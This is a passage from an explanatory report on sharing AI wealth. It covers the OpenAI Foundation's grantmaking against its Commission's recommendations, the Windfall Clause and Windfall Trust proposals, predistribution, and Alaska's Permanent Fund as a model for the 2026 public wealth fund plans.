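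The new rules moved slightly closer to the Commission's regional hubs. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities*, some community foundations and other regranting bodies, which pass money on to smaller groups, could now apply. Such a body could in principle let residents choose the recipients, but it would have to stay within the Foundation's three areas, accept closer supervision than other grantees, and give no money to individuals.

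Applicants in 2026 also had to show "a genuine interest" in exploring AI. They did not have to use OpenAI's products, and the Foundation says their choice of tools would not affect its decisions. The requirement still excludes a legal aid office that needs another lawyer and has no interest in AI. It also favours organisations that may become customers of the AI industry, in which the Foundation holds nearly all its wealth. The Commission, by contrast, had been willing to pay for places without any AI.

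### The larger programmes

The People-First AI Fund is a small part of the Foundation's plans. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (March 2026) said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That total includes the second $50 million for community groups, so the fund that came out of the public consultation accounts for about 5% of it. The rest was for life sciences, AI resilience (preparing society for the risks of AI), jobs and other community programmes. Some of this would be the first instalment of the undated $25 billion commitment.

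The Foundation's leaders chose these priorities. Taylor writes that "we've identified" three starting points in the life sciences: Alzheimer's disease, open health data, and diseases that kill many people but attract little funding. He says the Foundation had begun talking to unions, small business owners and economists about jobs. The Commission had also asked for health research, safety testing and help for displaced workers. This overlap may not reflect the Commission's influence, because anyone listing good uses for AI money in 2025 would probably have included all three.

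The publicly announced commitments since then include the following:

| Announced | Amount | Purpose | Where the benefits are meant to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $250 million | Research on jobs, help for displaced workers, ways to share AI's gains | Not specified |
| August 2026 | $100 million | Better use of existing medical treatments, starting with hepatitis C | United States |
| September 2026 | $60 million | Weather and crop-disease forecasts for small farmers | South and Southeast Asia, East Africa |
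| October 2026 | $50 million | Community services, arts and journalism | United States |
| October 2026 | $50 million, jointly with the Rockefeller Foundation | AI in city services | Worldwide |

The $250 million is an opening commitment rather than a set of grants. NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* reported that the first projects would follow later in the year and that the Foundation would run some of them itself. A foundation that runs its own programmes has more control over their quality, but those programmes have no independent grantee who might push back.

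It is harder to establish how much money has reached anybody. In August the OpenAI Foundation described itself as "well on our way" to $1 billion but gave no figure. Going by the Chinese report on its finances in December, the Foundation kept its promise early if approved grants count, but was well short of it if only payments count. Such a gap is normal because large grants are usually paid in instalments. The dashboard the Commission recommended would let anyone track the gap, but the Foundation's home page has a list of announcements instead.

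### Hepatitis C in Louisiana, rain in East Africa

In its $100 million health programme, the Foundation combines its own choices with other people's knowledge. The money goes to the Common Health Coalition, an American alliance of health organisations. The programme will begin in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, where the aim is to double the rate at which patients with hepatitis C are cured. A highly effective cure has existed for more than a decade, yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. AI tools would search scattered medical records for patients who had dropped out of care, so that a nurse could contact them.

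This is a promising use of money. The treatment works, the obstacle is specific, and anyone can check in a few years whether cure rates have doubled. But the listening sessions seem to have had little influence on the choice of disease. The Commission's report mentions in passing that OpenAI's staff were already working with a health system on hepatitis C care.

In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Anna Makanju, who runs the programme, promises "shared decision-making" with trusted organisations in the communities most affected. She argues that the people closest to a problem should determine which problems are worth solving. By that standard, patients and clinics in Louisiana should have been able to choose diabetes instead. They have only a chance to shape how a hepatitis C programme works, which is worth having but is much less than she describes.

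The farming programme is the clearest case of the Foundation spending on people outside the United States. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, the $60 million should bring weather forecasts to 100 million farmers within three years, or about 60 cents per farmer. Accurate forecasts used to require supercomputers that many poorer countries could not afford, but AI models now produce similar forecasts with a fraction of the computing power. The University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley will help national weather agencies adapt these models. Other organisations will turn the forecasts into advice and send it to farmers' phones.

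A farmer who mistakes an early shower for the start of the monsoon may plant too soon and lose the crop in the dry spell that follows. The Foundation cites randomised trials in which farmers who received timely forecasts changed what and when they planted, and says these decisions can raise incomes. If the programme comes close to its goal of reaching 100 million people, it could easily do more good per dollar than anything else the Foundation has announced. But a forecast helps only those who receive it, believe it and can afford to act on it.

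The Foundation selected all six organisations itself, and nobody asked the farmers whether they would have preferred fertiliser, insurance or the cash. Farmers will be able to report whether a forecast was right and whether the advice helped, and the organisations will test their messages on focus groups.

The money that followed from public consultation stayed entirely within the United States, while professional staff with no public mandate chose the programme that reached some of the world's poorest people. This contrast is uncomfortable for anyone who wants the public to decide, and critics who expect public choice to neglect foreigners could reasonably cite it. But OpenAI had told the Commission to concentrate on California, and the Foundation later wrote the rule limiting the fund to charities working mainly in the fifty states and Washington, D.C. The experience shows that people left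 out of a consultation tend to be left out of its results. It gives little indication of what a consultation that included East African farmers would have recommended.

The Foundation's commitments with a clear destination are both rounds of the People-First AI Fund, the hepatitis C programme and the farming programme. They total $260 million, of which $60 million, or 23%, is meant to help people outside the United States, though some of that will pass through American universities first. The other 77% would go to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

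That calculation leaves out a good deal. The cities programme, which the Rockefeller Foundation announced on 14 October, invited applications worldwide for grants of $500,000 to $2 million and builds on earlier projects in Cali, Cape Town and Rio de Janeiro. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease would eventually help patients everywhere, even if every researcher worked in Boston. The benefits of research spending may therefore be much more global than the grantees' addresses suggest, provided that the results are public and people in poorer countries can afford the drugs.

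### The Commission's own test

The Commission ended by asking for an independent report card on OpenAI and its competitors after one year, and suggested five things to check. By late 2026 there was enough evidence for a rough assessment of each.

There is little sign that the nonprofit adopted the mission and values charter that the Commission proposed. Taylor's update and the Foundation's home page both repeat the aim of benefiting all of humanity, and neither mentions a new charter. A charter may matter less than the Commission thought. OpenAI's charitable purpose already binds the Foundation, and a second document in equally broad language would not have settled whether the board should spend money on orchestras or on malaria.

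The next test was whether money had gone to civic groups and to "systems that return agency to people". It had, and the grants were large enough to matter to the recipients, but the two rounds of the People-First AI Fund total only $100 million, about 0.06% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The $250 million for workers could change this assessment, particularly if some of it pays for experiments in sharing AI's gains.

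The Commission set a more demanding standard for community governance, which it wanted to have a structure "with consequence". None of the Foundation's announcements describes a community body that can approve or block grants or set a budget. Outside advisers reviewed the first applications, and feedback from community groups helped shape the second round, but the board could have disregarded both.

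The record is mixed on the fourth test, which concerned the routines of philanthropy. The Commission would have welcomed the unrestricted grants, open calls and admission of regranting bodies. Its advice on staff has had less effect. It had hoped for staff from a wide range of economic backgrounds, including people who live close to the problems. Three of the five senior appointees Taylor announced in March 2026 had worked at OpenAI: co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Makanju, and Jeff Arnold, the director of operations. Taylor credits the Commission with the People-First AI Fund but doesn't mention term limits or regional hubs.

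In fairness, the Foundation was hiring its first managers. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences, came from Coefficient Giving, an established grantmaker, where Taylor says he had overseen more than $500 million of grants. Someone with that experience is more likely to spend a billion dollars well than a newcomer, however representative. By August the Foundation was advertising more than 20 further jobs, so it could still follow the Commission's advice.

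Finally, the Commission asked whether OpenAI's competitors had behaved with similar integrity, especially towards workers displaced by AI. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may pay for help for these workers, but Anthropic had not yet announced how the fund would be governed, so the company was no further ahead than OpenAI on sharing power.

### EyesOnOpenAI and the demand for independence

Some of the organisations the Commission heard were also campaigning against OpenAI's plans. The San Francisco Foundation, which took part in a listening session, was a leading member of EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of Californian nonprofits behind the April 2025 petition to the state's attorney general. The coalition wanted the state to establish the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets and, above all, to put them under the control of people independent of the company.

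On this view, a consultation run by OpenAI could not solve the problem, even if the people running it were sincere, because the company would still decide what to do with the answers. The Commission's own recommendations partly matched the coalition's position. The Commission asked for a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets, protection of the nonprofit from interference by the for-profit business, and continued oversight by the attorneys general after the restructuring.

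OpenAI rejected the petition, and the Foundation now describes itself as a separate nonprofit corporation that "operates independently" in support of its mission. It is legally separate, but it shares most of its directors with the company, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In the week of the first People-First grants, for example, OpenAI's for-profit arm opened its own $2 million call for research on AI and mental health, so a nonprofit offered money by "OpenAI" might not have known which organisation it came from. The company was then facing lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide.

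The coalition mainly demanded an independent board rather than public control. Such a board would have had less reason to favour projects that use AI or to worry about embarrassing the company, but its members could still have been unelected.

### What California did with its health insurers

California had faced a similar problem thirty years earlier, when several nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The largest, Blue Cross of California, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993 and sold some of the shares to the public. Blue Cross argued at first that it did not owe the value of the business to charity because it was still a nonprofit itself. Consumer groups and state regulators disagreed. The dispute ended in 1996 with roughly $3 billion in cash and shares going to two new foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and The California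 Endowment. The Endowment was due to receive the larger part.

The arrangement separated the charitable money from the company much more thoroughly than OpenAI's restructuring did. The foundations did not run WellPoint, and they had to sell down their shares over the following years. After that, they could fund WellPoint's critics without worrying about its share price. The OpenAI Foundation still holds shares in OpenAI and controls it, which gives the Foundation power over AI safety that a detached foundation would lack, but also creates a permanent conflict of interest in its grants.

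Separation gave the public a large health foundation but no vote in how it was run. The California Endowment has an appointed board, as the OpenAI Foundation does. Residents gained some influence later, when the Endowment chose to give it to them. In 2010, under Ross, it began Building Healthy Communities, a ten-year programme that committed about $1 billion to 14 low-income areas. Residents and local groups helped set priorities in each area and campaigned on matters such as school discipline and access to health care. The Endowment picked the areas and kept control of the budget.

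The Commission's regional hubs closely resemble the programme, whose Kern County branch was one of the organisations the Commission heard. Ross had seen a foundation share some of its influence without changing who sat on its board, so the idea was less utopian than the report's language makes it sound. But the programme was designed for a foundation that serves one state. Fourteen areas can cover a fair range of California's poorer communities, but a foundation with a duty to everyone alive would need hubs in cities such as Lagos and Dhaka before adding a second one in the Central Valley.

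## The Windfall Clause and the plans for a trust to distribute AI profits

OpenAI's capped-profit promise covered one company, and OpenAI and its investors could change the caps without asking anyone else. In *The Windfall Clause*, Oxford researchers O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a contract that any AI company could sign and an outside body could enforce. The company would agree to give away part of its profits if it ever earned a windfall, defined as annual profits above roughly 1% of everything the world produces in a year. The researchers thought a windfall unlikely but worth planning for, because the same technology might leave many people without work.

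### The trigger and the rates

A firm's payment for the year would depend on its pre-tax profits as a share of world output. The rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates as an illustration rather than a definite proposal. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level.

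| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in dollars | Rate on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose an AI company makes $2 trillion in profit in a year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $800 billion, or $160 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, about 8.5% of the profit and slightly more than everything the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. The company would owe the same amount in every year with the same profit.

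A company with profits of $1 trillion would owe only $8.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of world output. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco's exceeded 0.1%, and Apple's were about 0.06%.

The 1% rate would raise little money, but it would get firms into the habit of paying, give the body that receives the money some practice while the sums are small, and make it harder for a firm to claim later that it had never meant the promise seriously. Because the higher rates apply only to additional profits, a firm would always keep at least half of each extra dollar, whereas an investor who reached OpenAI's cap got nothing more.

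### A contract with somebody on the other side

The firm would sign its contract with a distributor, which would receive the money and pass it on. If the firm refused to pay, the distributor could sue. The firm also couldn't rewrite the terms with its own investors, as OpenAI did.

O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce the Windfall Clause, even though those courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift. The distributor could promise something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the firm's part in them, which would make the deal an ordinary contract. Courts also tend to uphold pledges to charities, especially when the charity has acted on them.

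Shareholders might complain that the directors had given away their money. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows reasonable donations, and its courts have taken the federal limit on tax deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. A company with a $5 trillion profit would owe about 15% under the clause. The directors could reply that courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would be absurd as a year's pay, but the options were worth far less when the company granted them. A shareholder would probably also have to sue within three years of the company signing the clause, long before any windfall.

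No court has tested such a contract, so these arguments remain predictions. The arrangement also depends on the distributor's independence, because trustees who were friendly with the company could agree to soften the terms. The public would then be no better protected than it was against an increase in the profit cap.

### Why sign before getting rich

Signing the Windfall Clause costs a firm very little if it has almost no chance of a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Based on a forecast of world output in 2060, the firm would owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10% a year and multiply by the 1% chance, which gives a present cost of about $650 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in that year alone.

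The benefits of signing would start at once. Researchers might prefer to work for a company that had signed, and one study cited in the Windfall Clause report found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages. Governments might also be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had already promised to share. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried something similar after making huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

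The chance to sign can disappear quickly. By the same arithmetic, if the firm instead had a 20% chance of a windfall and payments began in ten years (both numbers are invented), the promise would cost about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much. An AI company valued at over $1 trillion in 2026 is probably closer to this case than to the 2019 one, and its directors would find it much harder to tell a court that they had expected the promise to be cheap.

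No leading AI developer is publicly known to have signed the Windfall Clause. Valenti, who proposes reviving the idea in *The Intelligence Dividend*, writes that it has "mostly sat on the shelf". OpenAI must have known about it, since the company helped to fund the original research and O'Keefe's contact address in the report is an OpenAI one. Companies have preferred to offer shares on terms they set themselves. Anthropic has its Public Benefit Fund, and OpenAI backs voluntary donations of stock to an American public fund. Industry sources quoted in Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) expect these donations to be between 1% and 5%.

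*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes a theoretical case that firms should want to join a windfall agreement. In its mathematical model, companies compete to build transformative AI and can agree to share the winnings. They gain most from the agreement when the competition is most dangerous, because they then have more risk to share. The result depends on firms seeing the danger and trusting one another to sign, and nothing in the industry's record since then suggests that they do.

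### Three sketches of a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues are much less definite about what happens to the money after a firm pays. They want the distributor to do a lot of good per dollar, be hard to corrupt, have a legitimate claim to act for people everywhere, and be acceptable to the firms. On legitimacy, they are clear that everyone should have some voice because the money is for everyone. They suggest electing some or all of the decision-makers, giving international organisations a role, or giving individuals a right to sue, but they don't choose between these.

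The plans have conflicting aims. Experts who cared only about the good done per dollar would send most of the money to the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might not accept this. The report suggests that every country could receive a set amount each year, which would increase support but save fewer lives. Letting firms influence the spending would make them more willing to sign, but it would also give the winner of the AI race some of the power the scheme is supposed to spread.

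The report sketches three possible distributors:

- **Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund:** experts from several countries would choose grants, and rules could stop them approving any that mainly benefited their own country. The fund's charter would give an outside party the right to sue managers who neglected its purpose, since attorneys general have little incentive to do so.
- **AI for Good Fund:** specialist teams would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives could share the seats on the board above them.
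- **Windfall Trust:** all living people, or perhaps all adults, would be equal beneficiaries of a trust, which could pay them money or invest it for later.

Only the AI for Good Fund has seats for elected representatives, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't explain who would elect them. The Wellbeing Fund closely resembles a well-run foundation with better safeguards. The Windfall Trust is the most unusual of the three and the one that other people have tried to develop.

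### Rights in the Windfall Trust

The beneficiaries of a trust, unlike those of a charity, can usually sue if the trustees waste the money or favour themselves. Under the 2020 sketch, a farmer in Malawi would therefore have a legal claim on the windfall, but no say in who the trustees were. The only vote the sketch mentions is on whether the Trust should buy the company that pays into it, a purchase that might need the consent of a majority of everyone alive.

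Her claim might also be small. The $170.8 billion from the earlier example comes to about $21 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the Trust paid only the poorest tenth, each person would get about $210, which would matter much more to someone living on a few dollars a day.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, took up the idea and chose this second approach. In *The Windfall Trust*, the institute proposes a fund in which everyone born on Earth would have a share. It would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and work towards a minimum income for all. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

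In *The Missing Institution*, written when she was a founding researcher of that nonprofit, Anna Yelizarova argues that the payments should be a right, not charity, because AI depends on public data and knowledge that people built up together. She contrasts Alaska's oil dividend, which the state can cut in a bad year, with the payments that the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians make from casino revenue. Members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year, tribal law protects the payments, and the community governs the fund. The comparison is useful partly because it shows that a global version would lack a government able to pass such a law.

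The Trust's legal form and the country where it is set up could greatly change what "belonging to all of humanity" means. Yelizarova's talk outline, *Windfall Trust*, lists a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, companies in Gibraltar and Singapore, and a waqf, the perpetual endowment of Islamic law. Members of a Swiss association normally vote on its affairs, while beneficiaries of a trust can sue but normally can't vote. In these plans, neither Yelizarova nor the institute says who would appoint the trustees or how anyone could remove them.

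As of 2026, the Windfall Trust is a nonprofit that publishes articles and a newsletter about AI and the economy. Deric Cheng, who writes for it, describes its work as guiding society through the economic transition and does not mention a fund. There is no public sign of a trust that holds money for the world's population. The research could still be useful without a Windfall Clause because, as Yelizarova points out, the same legal arrangements could deliver a global basic income funded another way.

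### Profits that never reach the trigger

Yelizarova herself calls the original Clause "likely insufficient", because companies can shift profits, hide them or reinvest them. The contract can block some of these tricks fairly easily by binding the parent company and counting the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earns them. If the company sold its AI to a firm that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit.

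Reinvestment is a harder problem. If the company in the earlier example spent an extra $1 trillion on research, its profit would fall to $1 trillion and its payment from $170.8 billion to $8.8 billion. Saving $162 billion wouldn't justify spending the trillion, but a company that wanted to spend it anyway, to stay ahead of its competitors, could keep doing so for decades and owe very little. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want to punish sensible investment, so they can't ignore what firms spend, and they leave the accounting rules for later.

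The trigger could instead be based on the company's stock market value, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. The firm could then pay in shares, so it wouldn't need cash in a year without profits. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant works in a similar way. Valenti would avoid the wait by charging large AI data centres a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity. That charge would be hard to dodge but wouldn't raise much at first. At $3 per megawatt-hour, a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would pay about $26 million.

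An AI boom could also create enormous wealth without a windfall at any single company. One firm earning $5.5 trillion would owe about $871 billion, but five firms earning $1.1 trillion each would owe about $49 billion in total. Yelizarova expects the gains to be split among AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and the businesses that replace their workers, in which case the Clause might raise almost nothing even if the economy became very unequal. Lower thresholds would help, but they would make the promise more expensive and firms even less willing to sign.

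### Who would authorise a global distributor

A company can give its money to anyone, but that doesn't give the recipient authority to act for humanity. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, counts needing to persuade only individual firms, not political majorities, as an advantage. This makes the scheme easier to start, but it also means that no public would have approved a body that might spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, more than most governments.

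Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes often have more legitimacy, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause. They object to national taxes because the money would mostly stay in the few rich countries where AI companies are based. They propose that an independent international body, which someone would also have to appoint, decide when a tax is good enough to release a firm from its promise.

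The more the distributor has to decide, the stronger the mandate it needs, because each choice gives people more reason to ask who put it in charge. Trustees who paid everyone the same amount would still have to choose investments and set the pace of payments, but they wouldn't have to choose between preventing malaria and funding schools. Equal payments are therefore the easiest to defend without an election, but they are probably not the best use of the money. The report cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that malaria prevention and deworming do more good per dollar than cash.

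### Spreading ownership before the windfall

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning think that any plan to share the money afterwards starts too late. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that a company rich enough to trigger the Clause would be powerful enough to overturn, evade or ignore it. Huang and Manning also doubt that governments would let a company become that rich. The United States broke up the Bell System, its old telephone monopoly, whose revenue was only about 0.4% of world output at its peak.

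Under the Clause, a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of its profits. The article mistakenly gives the figure as about 1.81% of profits, which makes the Clause look weaker than it is. The article's argument about power holds despite this error, because a company that kept the other 82% would still be richer than most countries.

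In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning call instead for predistribution, which means giving people skills, tools and property before the wealth becomes concentrated. Their model is the GI Bill of 1944, through which American veterans got education, home loans and business loans rather than only a cheque. For AI, they suggest training, cheap access to computing power, and shares in AI companies. For instance, a trucking firm that switched to driverless lorries might have to give its former drivers part of the company.

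Predistribution has an advantage on the question of who decides, because people who own something and can earn their own living are in a better position to bargain than people who wait for a payment that somebody else can cut. But Liu objects in *Defining Predistribution* that the idea is ill-defined, since it can cover almost anything other than taxes and benefits. Huang and Manning blur even that line. They would let taxes on AI profits pay for a national investment fund, and they accept that a basic income would count as predistribution if it came early enough, so much of their disagreement with the Windfall Clause is about timing.

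The plan also changes if AI eventually does nearly all the work. Training would then be worth little, and owning part of the AI would be worth a lot. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue on roughly these grounds that everyone should have an ownership stake. Noema's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* uses Australia's superannuation system as its working example. Employers and workers have paid into the system since 1991, and it now holds $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But it took more than thirty years of wages to build, and a worker in Bangladesh has no share in it.

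Ownership doesn't always bring control. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains that under a basic income, citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A state investment fund adds a shareholder's vote, but the government casts it. Giving each person their own shares would give citizens more control, provided that they kept them. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and had little idea what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a small group ended up owning the companies. Yelizarova notes that Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, helped by a steadier economy and a campaign to explain it. A common fund avoids this danger because nobody can sell their part of it, but somebody has to run it on everyone's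 behalf.

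## Public wealth funds: Alaska's dividend and the 2026 plans for AI companies

A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or direct payments to residents. Alaska has run one for half a century. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil money and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Elected politicians divide up the returns. The fund holds about $86 billion, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders both proposed something similar for AI companies. With such a fund, politicians whom voters can remove would decide how the money is used, rather than the board of a company's nonprofit parent.

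### Alaska's oil money

In 1969 Alaska sold drilling leases at Prudhoe Bay for about $900 million, several times its annual budget. The state spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans felt they had gained little from it. The trans-Alaska pipeline was about to bring in much more money, so the legislature and Governor Jay Hammond asked voters to amend the state constitution, which they did in 1976 by about two to one.

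The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. The state can invest this principal but can never spend it. Investment earnings go to the general budget unless a law provides otherwise. The amendment doesn't mention dividends. Only an ordinary statute has ever provided for them, although Reason describes the amendment and the laws that followed as guaranteeing a payout to anyone who has lived in Alaska for a year.

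The legislature passed the first dividend law in 1980. It would have paid people $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1982 because it treated newcomers as lesser citizens, and the state paid everyone $1,000 instead. Children get the same amount as adults. The statute then set the dividend by a formula:

dividend = ½ × 21% × (the fund's net income over five years) ÷ number of eligible residents

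Since 21% of five years' income is about one average year's income, the formula gives residents roughly half of what the fund earns. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years and 640,000 people qualified, each would receive about $3,280. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

### A vote, a veto and a court ruling

Low oil prices left Alaska with a budget deficit in the late 1990s. In September 1999 the legislature asked voters whether the state should use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% voted no. The vote was only advisory, but politicians were reluctant to touch the dividend for the next 17 years.

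Oil prices fell again in 2014, and this time the state's deficit reached billions of dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money the legislature had approved for dividends, so each eligible Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the statute required the state to pay the full amount automatically.

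The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in August 2017 that the legislature must approve the money for dividends every year and that the governor can veto it. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, and the court held that the 1976 amendment creating the Permanent Fund made no exception for dividends. The dividend therefore competes with schools, police and roads for money in the state budget.

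In 2018 the legislature limited how much it could withdraw from the fund, and the limit is now 5% of the fund's average value over five years. It didn't set a rule for dividing this money between dividends and services, so supporters of each argue about the split every spring. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 payment was the same in dollars as the first one but bought less than a third as much. The old formula, which the legislature has never repealed, would have produced more than $3,500.

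### What the dividend did for Alaskans

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment from Alaska's dividend, despite the usual worry that paying everybody will lead some to stop working. Their paper, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), compared Alaska with a weighted blend of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while dividend spending created jobs for others. But a payment of one or two thousand dollars is too small to live on, so the finding is weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI dividend large enough to replace a salary.

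The dividend has reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that it kept between 15,000 and 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year, in a state of about 740,000 people. It also has some drawbacks. In *Universal Cash and Crime* (2020), Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that police in Anchorage dealt with 14% more substance-abuse incidents on the day after payment and 10% more over the next four weeks. Property crime fell by 8% over the same four weeks.

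These studies compare having the dividend with not having one. Alaska's legislature faces a different choice, between paying the dividend and spending the same money on schools or clinics, and the research doesn't settle which does more good. There is better evidence on who loses most when the dividend shrinks. Gunnar Knapp, Berman and Guettabi compared the state's options for closing its deficit in 2016 and found that cutting dividends would take the largest share of income from the poorest households. Each recipient loses the same amount regardless of income, so larger families lose more.

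### Cash, services and saving

Alaskans voted to save in 1976 and to protect their dividends in 1999. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy as governor after he promised to pay full dividends and to repay what Walker had withheld. The next year Dunleavy tried to cut $130 million from the state university and to cut other services. In response, opponents gathered tens of thousands of signatures to remove him from office, and he backed down on much of the plan. In 2022 voters re-elected him but rejected, by about 70% to 30%, a constitutional convention that some of the dividend's supporters had hoped would protect it permanently.

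Many of these voters evidently wanted both the dividend and the services it competes with, which is easier in a state with no income tax or statewide sales tax. The 1999 ballot didn't clarify what they would give up, because it offered one plan to accept or reject. Nobody asked Alaskans to choose between a smaller dividend, a new tax and fewer teachers. Without clear instruction from voters, the legislature has spent most of the fund's yearly payout on services. About a fifth of the payout went to the 2025 dividend.

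Voters in other states have not always insisted on cash. Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education (Fortune, 2026), and the Texas fund is due to give schools nearly $5 billion for the 2026–27 school year. In 2022 about 70% of New Mexico's voters agreed to take more out of their fund each year, mostly for early childhood education. But New Mexicans had never received a dividend, so they had no payments to give up. Voters may defend whatever use of the money they already benefit from. If so, how an AI fund's money is used in its first few years would matter a great deal.

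No Alaska legislature has spent the fund's principal, because the constitution forbids it and changing the constitution requires another statewide vote. Future Alaskans, who can't vote, have therefore had firmer protection than the people who receive the dividend now.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI published its proposal on 6 April 2026 in a policy paper that also covered the electric grid and the social safety net (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The company called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

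The fund is still only a suggestion, and the proposal leaves open who would vote its shares and who would set the payout. Tech Policy Press called the proposal's mechanisms vague. This matters because the public's gain depends partly on where the fund gets its shares. If companies donate them, the public gains their full value. If the government borrows money to buy them at the market price, citizens gain only if the shares later earn more than the loan costs, and they could lose money. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to the paper, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and was reviewing possible grants for people working on such ideas.

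### A 5 percent stake for the government

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a more specific arrangement in early talks with the Trump administration. OpenAI and other leading AI companies would each give the public a 5% stake. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post that quotes the report, describes a fund modelled on Alaska's that would pay both the government and citizens.

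In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Steven Hill and John Menke describe a plan for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to give the Treasury shares worth about $800 billion, which it would use up over time. If the Treasury sold a tenth of the original shares each year and the rest grew in value by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, after which the money would run out. That averages roughly $410 a year for each American. Hill and Menke think this is far too small and want a permanent fund like Norway's, whose returns now contribute more to the Norwegian budget than oil does.

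The reports don't establish who would vote the shares. In the nearest precedent, the government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025 and took no board seat. Trump told TIME around the start of October that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about such a stake.

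At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares to provide it, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, would lose about $14 billion and so would fund part of a gift to one government.

### Sanders's bill

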